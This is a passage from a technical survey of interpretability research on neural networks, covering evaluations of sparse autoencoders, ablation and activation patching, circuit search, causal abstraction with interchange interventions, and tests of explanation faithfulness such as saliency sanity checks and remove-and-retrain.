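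The features themselves did differ, however. In the random networks, they tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score is a poor test. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training, and they note that earlier comparisons with random networks found a clear difference in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

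Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead of the model. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. They trained all three on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They tested descriptions and reconstruction, as well as how well single features predict a concept and whether features allow precise edits, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

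| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because its directions can learn a lot within their allowed range. A direction at the limit of that range can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting value, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with fully random parts did worse on some measures. Their explained variance was about 0.6, and with a random decoder the score for edits fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

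Even so, in one comparison a random decoder predicted a concept as well as the trained one, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Tests of usefulness

Practical tasks give stronger evidence because they show whether a method beats the alternatives. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

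The researchers tested whether a practitioner would benefit from adding sparse autoencoder probes to her existing methods and choosing whichever method did best on validation data for each task. With plenty of balanced data, she would choose a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average test result would get slightly worse. Adding the probes also brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, the sparse autoencoder probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

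Logistic regression also generally handled changed data better than probes built from readable concepts, though one might expect the reverse. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes as usual on eight tasks and tested them on 300 altered examples, for instance in a different language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. For a probe that detected mentions of a living room, replacing its eight features with the single most relevant one raised its AUROC on the altered data by 0.024, apparently because some of the eight had matched the training data by accident.

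*AxBench* tests steering as well as detection. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models and had a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an incoherent answer gets no credit for mentioning the concept. Prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own features.

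Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that inaccurate descriptions were part of the problem. They chose features by comparing them with the topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Steering then came close to LoRA, a light form of finetuning, but remained behind prompting. However, they filtered for features likely to affect the output and kept only the 50 best matches for each site and layer. Their result therefore shows that some features are good for steering, but not that a user can find one for any concept she needs. Their method also requires labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

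Korznikov and colleagues cite further negative results on practical tasks, which Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025.

Sparse autoencoders have also had successes, several of which involved finding something that nobody had specified beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues list three successes from 2024. Marks and colleagues used circuits of sparse autoencoder features to find and remove bias in classifiers. Smith and Brinkmann found misaligned features in a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. When labelled data was scarce, Karvonen and colleagues stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, more effectively than with the alternatives they tried. Each of these papers studies one example in detail, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour. When they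 used sparse autoencoders to look for spurious patterns and errors in datasets, the results seemed promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results.

If sparse autoencoders do worse than ordinary probes at classification, that is not strong evidence against using them to discover unknown concepts. In a classification task, someone has already named the concept and labelled the examples, which gives an ordinary probe the advantage. The relevant comparison for discovery is with other ways of finding unknown concepts, and the experiment with spurious patterns is closer to that.

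### When the features are unique

Identifiability theory asks under what conditions the data single out one set of features. Suppose the activations really are h = Dz. For any invertible matrix R,

Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz)

so a different set of directions, with different strengths, rebuilds the activations equally well. Good reconstruction therefore can't identify the features. Sparsity helps because for most choices of R the new strengths Rz have many more non-zero entries than z. Some freedom always remains, since renumbering the features or measuring their strengths in other units changes nothing that matters. The best possible guarantee is that the features are unique up to order and scale.

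Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder has such a guarantee. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, such as two reviews with different sentiments or topics. Nobody has to specify which concepts changed or how many there are. If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. This limit comes from the data, whereas the merged feature in the earlier example came from the penalty.

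Joshi and colleagues leave open the practical question of whether the assumptions hold when people use such methods on real models. Checking them directly would require already knowing the model's concepts. An indirect check is to repeat the training with different random seeds. If the features were unique and training found them, every run would give the same dictionary apart from order and scale. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

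This doesn't settle whether the conditions fail, because training may not find the best solution. In the artificial data with equally common features, TopK recovered almost every feature, while BatchTopK recovered only three from the same kind of activations. The data therefore contained enough information, and BatchTopK missed it. For a large language model, there is no list of true features to check against, so researchers can't tell in this way whether a failure comes from the data or the training.

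## Intervening on internal parts, and why several explanations can fit

A researcher can change a model's activations, rather than only read them, and watch the output. These experiments show that a component affects a behaviour, but often can't show that it is the only one that does, even in a network with just two components.

Suppose components A and B each copy an input bit x, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if either component is 1. The output then always equals x.

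### Removing a component

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else.

In the example, setting B to 0 leaves the output equal to A, so A alone is sufficient. Setting A to 0 shows that B alone is also sufficient. With both at 0, the output is the same for every input, so {A} and {B} are both minimal circuits, meaning that each is sufficient and cannot be made smaller. But neither component is necessary, because the other still supplies the bit. One researcher could report that the network uses A, while another reports with equally good evidence that it uses B.

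The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. If ablation sets B to 1, the output is always 1, so B now looks necessary and A no longer looks sufficient. In real networks, researchers usually replace the activation with zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where this choice reverses the conclusion. A small Qwen language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly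 the same values on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital, a distinction that the comparison with random neurons could not reveal.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching, as in the earlier swap between Paris and Rome, replaces values in one run with values from a run on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions for the swap between an original ("clean") prompt and a "corrupt" one that lacks the relevant information. Noising writes a corrupt value into the clean run to test whether the patched part is necessary, while denoising writes a clean value into the corrupt run to test whether it is sufficient.

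In the example, let x be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run. Noising A gives 0 OR 1 = 1, so the output doesn't change and A has an effect of zero. Denoising A gives 1 OR 0 = 1, which restores the clean output, so A has an effect of 100 per cent. If the output were A AND B, the two results would be reversed. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore make the same component look irrelevant or fully responsible, depending on which direction it uses.

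### Searching for a circuit

To search for a circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between words, while MLP blocks process each word's activations separately. Every component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. An edge represents what one component contributes to a later component's input. The graph for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 32,500 edges.

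The researchers then choose a task, collect prompts with clear right answers, and look for edges they can remove. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, removes the edges with the smallest measured effects under activation patching. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients. Other methods train an on/off switch for every edge at once, rewarding accuracy and penalising the number of edges left on. Finally, the researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit and compare the circuit's answers with the full model's.

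Removing parts one at a time can give different circuits depending on the order. In the OR network, removing A first changes nothing, so the search discards A and must then keep B, whereas a search that tests B first returns A. The search can also miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a third component C also copies the bit, and the output is A OR (B AND C). A search that starts by removing A ends with {B, C}, although A alone would be enough.

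Testing every subset would avoid this problem, but 12 components already have 4,096 subsets, and GPT-2's edges have about 2 to the power of 32,500. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites Adolfi and colleagues (2024) for the claim that enumerating the circuits of a complex model is computationally intractable, and as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. In practice, researchers use shortcuts such as testing one edge at a time.

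### When another component takes over

Now change the example so that B copies the bit only when A is 0:

B = x AND NOT A

In the intact network, only A carries the bit, and B is always 0. Setting A to 0 still leaves the output correct, just as in the original network, because B then becomes equal to x.

Real models contain backups of this kind. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, which stay largely inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally supply a name, and then take over the task. McGrath and colleagues (2023) gave the name "hydra effect" to a similar pattern, in which another component compensates after researchers ablate an important head or layer. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component did not contribute.

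In the example, recording B's activation in the intact network is enough to tell a backup from a duplicate, because a duplicate's activation varies with the input and a backup's stays at 0.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching results are easier to judge if researchers first predict what each swap will do. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to make and test such predictions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if matching changes to the two always have matching effects.

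The standard test is an interchange intervention. It uses a base input b and a source input s. The researcher runs the network on s, records the activation of the part matched to a variable V, and writes it into a run on b. In the algorithm, V gets the value it would have on s. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the probability that the two outputs agree:

IIA = P[ network(b, part ← value on s) = algorithm(b, V ← value on s) ]

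If b and s are always the same input, this is just the ordinary accuracy with which the network matches the algorithm.

A natural algorithm for the original OR network stores the bit in V and outputs V, so swapping V should always make the output equal to s.

| b | s | Predicted output | Output after swapping A | Output after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
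| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hypothesis that A carries the bit predicts three of the four cases, and the hypothesis that A and B carry it together predicts all four. Three is only one more than a component with no effect would score, since the output would then stay at b, which equals s half the time. The test can also detect a backup. Swapping B alone scores three in the original network but only two when B is a backup, because B is then 0 in both runs.

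In a larger example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ equals Y₂. For the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is no. For the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), Y₁ is false. Writing this value into the base run makes Y₁ and Y₂ equal, which changes the answer to yes. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network that gives the same answer as the algorithm after every such swap.

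In a trained network, nobody knows where Y₁ is, and it may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation of a layer's activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Even a perfect IIA doesn't show how the swapped components combine, or even that they all matter. Swapping A and B together scores four out of four whether the output is A OR B, A AND B, or just A with B ignored. It also doesn't show where the computation happens, since swapping the final output would also get a perfect score. And IIA tests only activations that some input produces, so it doesn't show how the network responds to others.

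### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could count the explanations for each one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

They began by searching for circuits. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, which makes 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25, but the average fits the larger number.)

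They also worked in the other direction, starting from algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas available to them. One computes "a or b" and "not both", then requires both to hold. The other computes "b but not a" and "a but not b", then requires either. Both achieved perfect IIA, with a total of 159 different mappings to the network.

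Some of these explanations differ in uninteresting ways. Every sub-network with perfect accuracy counted as a circuit, so adding an edge that does nothing could turn one circuit into two. But the researchers excluded simple relabelling, such as exchanging 0 and 1, and found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer statistically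 significant beyond four gates.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Large language models learn far more than four tasks, so each task might have only one circuit. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with indirect object identification, a standard task in circuit research. The model is given text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should prefer "Juana" to "Kristi" as the next word. The researchers found a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

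The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each performed the task with 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers set all other edges to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find other circuits that performed well after removing any one of the three from the model.

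These circuits are not simple duplicates like A and B. When the researchers removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names, even though all but 96 of the larger circuit's edges remained. Either the shared edges matter a great deal, or other edges interfere with the larger circuit when the smaller one is missing.

Chen and colleagues conclude that having several mechanisms for a task is part of the model's normal operation, not something that ablation triggers. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that a search that rewards accuracy can find a set of edges that performs the task with everything else set to zero. The intact model may not use those edges in the same way.

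Yavuz reduced the search to 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. The questions had two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King* (the intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar). Yavuz patched in activations from the simpler question about the main character and checked whether the model now preferred the intermediate answer. It did on 28 of the 32 questions across three small models when all 12 neurons were patched, and never when 12 random neurons were patched.

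Fewer neurons were often enough to change the answer. For *The Lion King*, the smallest effective subset had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were found for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had a strong one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs an independent test.

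According to Joshi and colleagues, an ablation supports a claim about its effect on the prompts tested, but does not yet identify a unique location.

### Swaps that open a new pathway

According to a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2023), recounted by Méloux and colleagues, swapping along a learned direction can also activate a dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, but through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

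For example, suppose a network has three activations. Both h₁ and h₃ equal the input bit, h₂ is always 0, and the output is h₃ + 2h₂. Normally h₃ carries the bit to the output, and nothing uses h₁. A researcher who studies only h₁ and h₂ swaps activations along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2. With base b and source s, this adds (s − b)/2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the output becomes

b + 2 · (s − b)/2 = s

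The direction predicts all four cases, although swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone does nothing. It combines an activation that tracks the bit but has no effect with a constant one that would have an effect if it changed.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) replied in part that explanations found this way still predict what interventions do and let people control the network. This is true in the example, where anyone can use the direction to set the output. But anyone who concludes that the bit travels through h₁ and h₂, and so deletes h₃, will break the network.

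*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps can find such false matches, and reports experiments in which some do. These maps combine features that have no causal relation to each other into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, a grammatical subject's gender could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Flexible mappings fit any algorithm

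The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test tells researchers nothing about the network. Their theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
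- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is an invertible map of each layer's activations that makes the network match the algorithm on every interchange intervention.

Roughly, this works because each activation identifies its input exactly. An unrestricted map can work out the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that produces the required output. The map has then carried out the algorithm, even though the network may have done something quite different.

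Random networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but Sutter and colleagues tested them. They trained small invertible neural networks as maps on the task with Juana and Kristi. These maps reached a perfect IIA on Pythia language models with random weights at every size tested. They could also align the algorithm with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. With linear maps, IIA on the largest model (410 million parameters) approached a perfect score only at the end of the model's training, and it roughly tracked the model's accuracy.

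The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In the experiments, the learned maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used names absent from training. On a version of the shapes task, even the flexible maps scored only about 50 per cent for an algorithm that first copies one object. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were too small. If so, neither a low score nor a high one shows whether the model uses a given algorithm.

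Large probes have the same weakness, and here too a comparison with a random network helps to show how much the map is doing.

### Restricting the mapping

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to believe the features are linear. Some evidence supports this belief. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations. However, most studies have used linear maps, which would probably miss a non-linear variable.

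Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, because it might exclude meaningful structure. They would rather treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. In the experiments in *Parasite Features*, rotations, which are linear, fail to recover meaningful representations on tasks that need more flexibility, but more flexible maps are more likely to find spurious pathways.

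Another option is to restrict where the network can represent each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every intervention, this may not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, called constructive abstraction, divides the network's variables into separate blocks and assigns one block to each variable of the algorithm.

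Restricting the map can exclude some false matches, but it does not remove redundancy. The OR network has two minimal circuits even without a map, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings by searching sets of neurons, without rotating the activations. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. This would exclude the explanation of the OR network that mentions only A, because B also affects the output in some swaps.

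They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

### Circuits that carry over to new inputs

Some circuits work reliably on inputs that were not used to find them. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model reads A B C D and later A B C, and should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

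Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation seems to come from the search used to find them. Circuits for rare words were larger, and different bands had different edges, but repeated searches within one band also returned different edges. Edges found for one band also helped with the others, and swapping internal activations between bands worked too. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

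A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The same tests detected this difference, but in the Pythia models they could still have missed advantages smaller than roughly one to three percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, and a shared core recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy in all five models.

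Other circuits have a narrower range. Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons also affected answers to rephrasings of the same question, but had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. One variant is a three-person version of the Juana and Kristi sentence. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. For some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

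A circuit can also carry over to other tasks because it contains parts that the model uses for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it.

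The successes on copying and agreement all involved narrow tasks with answers that researchers could check automatically. The new inputs changed the words but not the task, and the researchers tested the circuits by running them on these inputs instead of comparing lists of edges. Because single searches were so noisy, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

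## Criteria an explanation is asked to meet

Makou and colleagues could run a circuit and check its answers, but they couldn't compare it with the circuit the model uses, because nobody knows what that circuit is. Attribution has the same problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model wouldn't need to estimate their importance.

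Looking at an explanation doesn't help much in judging whether the method worked. If a heat map for a picture of a boat highlights only the water, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned to recognise boats by the water around them. Researchers therefore list properties that a good explanation should have and test for those.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations doesn't measure faithfulness either, because it measures whether the model seems to reason as people do.

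An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

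They find that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, none of which they endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The assumption that two models with the same outputs use the same mechanism justifies measuring how often a simple stand-in, such as a decision tree, gives the same output as the original model. Researchers who study circuits have to reject this assumption, because two networks can reach the same outputs by different mechanisms.

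The assumption about similar inputs justifies stability tests, which require the explanation to stay almost the same when the input changes slightly. These tests can penalise a correct explanation. In the earlier lending model, where points stop increasing at an income of 50,000, applicants who earn 49,900 and 50,100 get almost the same result. The gradient is 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second, and both values are correct.

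The assumption that features contribute independently to the output justifies deleting them one at a time. This assumption fails for the product model x₁x₂, where deleting either feature removes the whole output.

One counterexample is enough to show that a method is not always faithful, and critics keep finding them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to continue, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. (This need not apply to a model that is already simple.) They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or region of inputs. That is close to the error bound ε that a theory would supply, but they leave the measure for others to define.

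### Twelve properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) has the most systematic list of criteria. It collects twelve properties from earlier work and gives at least one automatic test for each.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | It is true of the model | Randomise the model's weights and see whether it changes |
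| Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour | Keep only the features it names and see whether the output stays the same |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare two models that always give the same outputs |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Alter the input slightly |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this output from others | Compare explanations of two different outputs |
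| Covariate complexity | Its features are concepts that people understand | Check whether each feature matches a single concept |
| Compactness | It is short | Count its features or rules |
| Composition | Its format is clear | Compare generated examples with real ones |
| Confidence | It includes accurate measures of certainty | Check those measures |
| Context | It suits the user's needs | Estimate the cost of acting on it |
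| Coherence | It fits what people already believe | Compare it with experts' annotations |
| Controllability | The user can influence it | Measure the effect of feedback |

Correctness here means faithfulness, and coherence means plausibility.

Nauta and colleagues then examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences. Of these, 58 per cent included some quantitative evaluation, 33 per cent offered only selected examples, and 22 per cent tested the method on people. Seventy-three papers, about 40 per cent of those with a quantitative evaluation, measured only one property, often coherence rather than faithfulness.

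The practice was improving slowly over those years, and researchers still use the list. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, takes several of its tests from the list. Nauta and colleagues recommend combining tests to cover as many of the properties as possible, but give no rule for weighing one property against another.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and made new maps at each stage. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels, which memorised their training images but could only guess on new ones. A map that reflects what a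 network has learned should change in both tests.

The gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the gradient at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient backwards, failed because it produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model. They had seemed convincing because a person would expect a bird classifier to rely on the edges of the bird.

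Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass depends on how the researcher compares the maps. After the researchers randomised the top layers, the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals, but maps of the absolute scores stayed similar and still showed the bird's outline. Both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so with a baseline of zero they score zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears in every map.

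The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses models trained to name only one object in images that combine several, such as a digit and a shape. On these images, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlight the object that determines the label, and their maps differ from a random network's, so both methods pass. When an image contains only one object, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight.

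Passing is weak evidence in any case. A useless method that used the weights to generate random scores would also pass.

Researchers can run the same control on any method, and earlier sections described its use with probes, sparse autoencoders and maps between networks and algorithms. What a failure means depends on the claim being tested. Even a random network has some useful structure. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which the architecture alone, without training on other images, can remove noise from a picture. A probe that succeeds on a random network is therefore right about the activations, and its success counts only against claims about what training added. The choice of what to randomise also matters, as Heap and colleagues showed in experiments with random weights and noisy inputs.

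### Deleting the important features

If a method correctly ranks pixels by importance, deleting the top ones should degrade the prediction most. But a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters by deleting a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet pictures. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures with pixels deleted in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

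They therefore proposed the remove and retrain (ROAR) test. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour in both the training and test pictures. They then trained five networks from scratch and averaged their accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all appeared to work without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than a random ranking on any of three image collections, and often did worse. They also did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad did no better than random either, although it averages 15 gradients. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

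Retraining also means that the test measures a different network from the original. Suppose a lender's data contains income and tax paid, which rise and fall together, and its model uses only income. If someone deletes income and retrains, the new model uses tax and is just as accurate, so income appears unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest deleting features in several steps, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant features are gone.

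The two questions have different answers in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use. The data has 16 features, which all share a source of noise, but only four carry information about the label. Deleting the 12 uninformative features quickly ruins a linear model's performance. If the model is retrained, performance doesn't drop until informative features are deleted too. Hooker and colleagues treat the drop without retraining as an error in that test. But the fitted model gives weight to the 12 features, because it uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows that this model depends on them, even though retraining correctly shows that a new model could do without them.

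ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than InputIBA, and that blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and a related test. A likely reason is that a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, so deleting a solid patch destroys more information than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods removed whole objects.

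### Ablating the rest of the model

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers overwrite the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including which value to write in, whether to overwrite whole components or single edges, and which words to overwrite at. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same choices.

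Their main example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi. Let Δ be the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is then

100 × Δ(circuit) / Δ(full model)

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87 per cent. They had described the circuit as a set of edges but overwritten whole components. When Miller and colleagues overwrote edges instead, which matches the original hypothesis better, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores also changed with the order of the names in the sentence and the number of examples used to compute an average activation.

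Even the order of averaging and taking percentages changed the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's Δ is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average while matching the model on few individual sentences.

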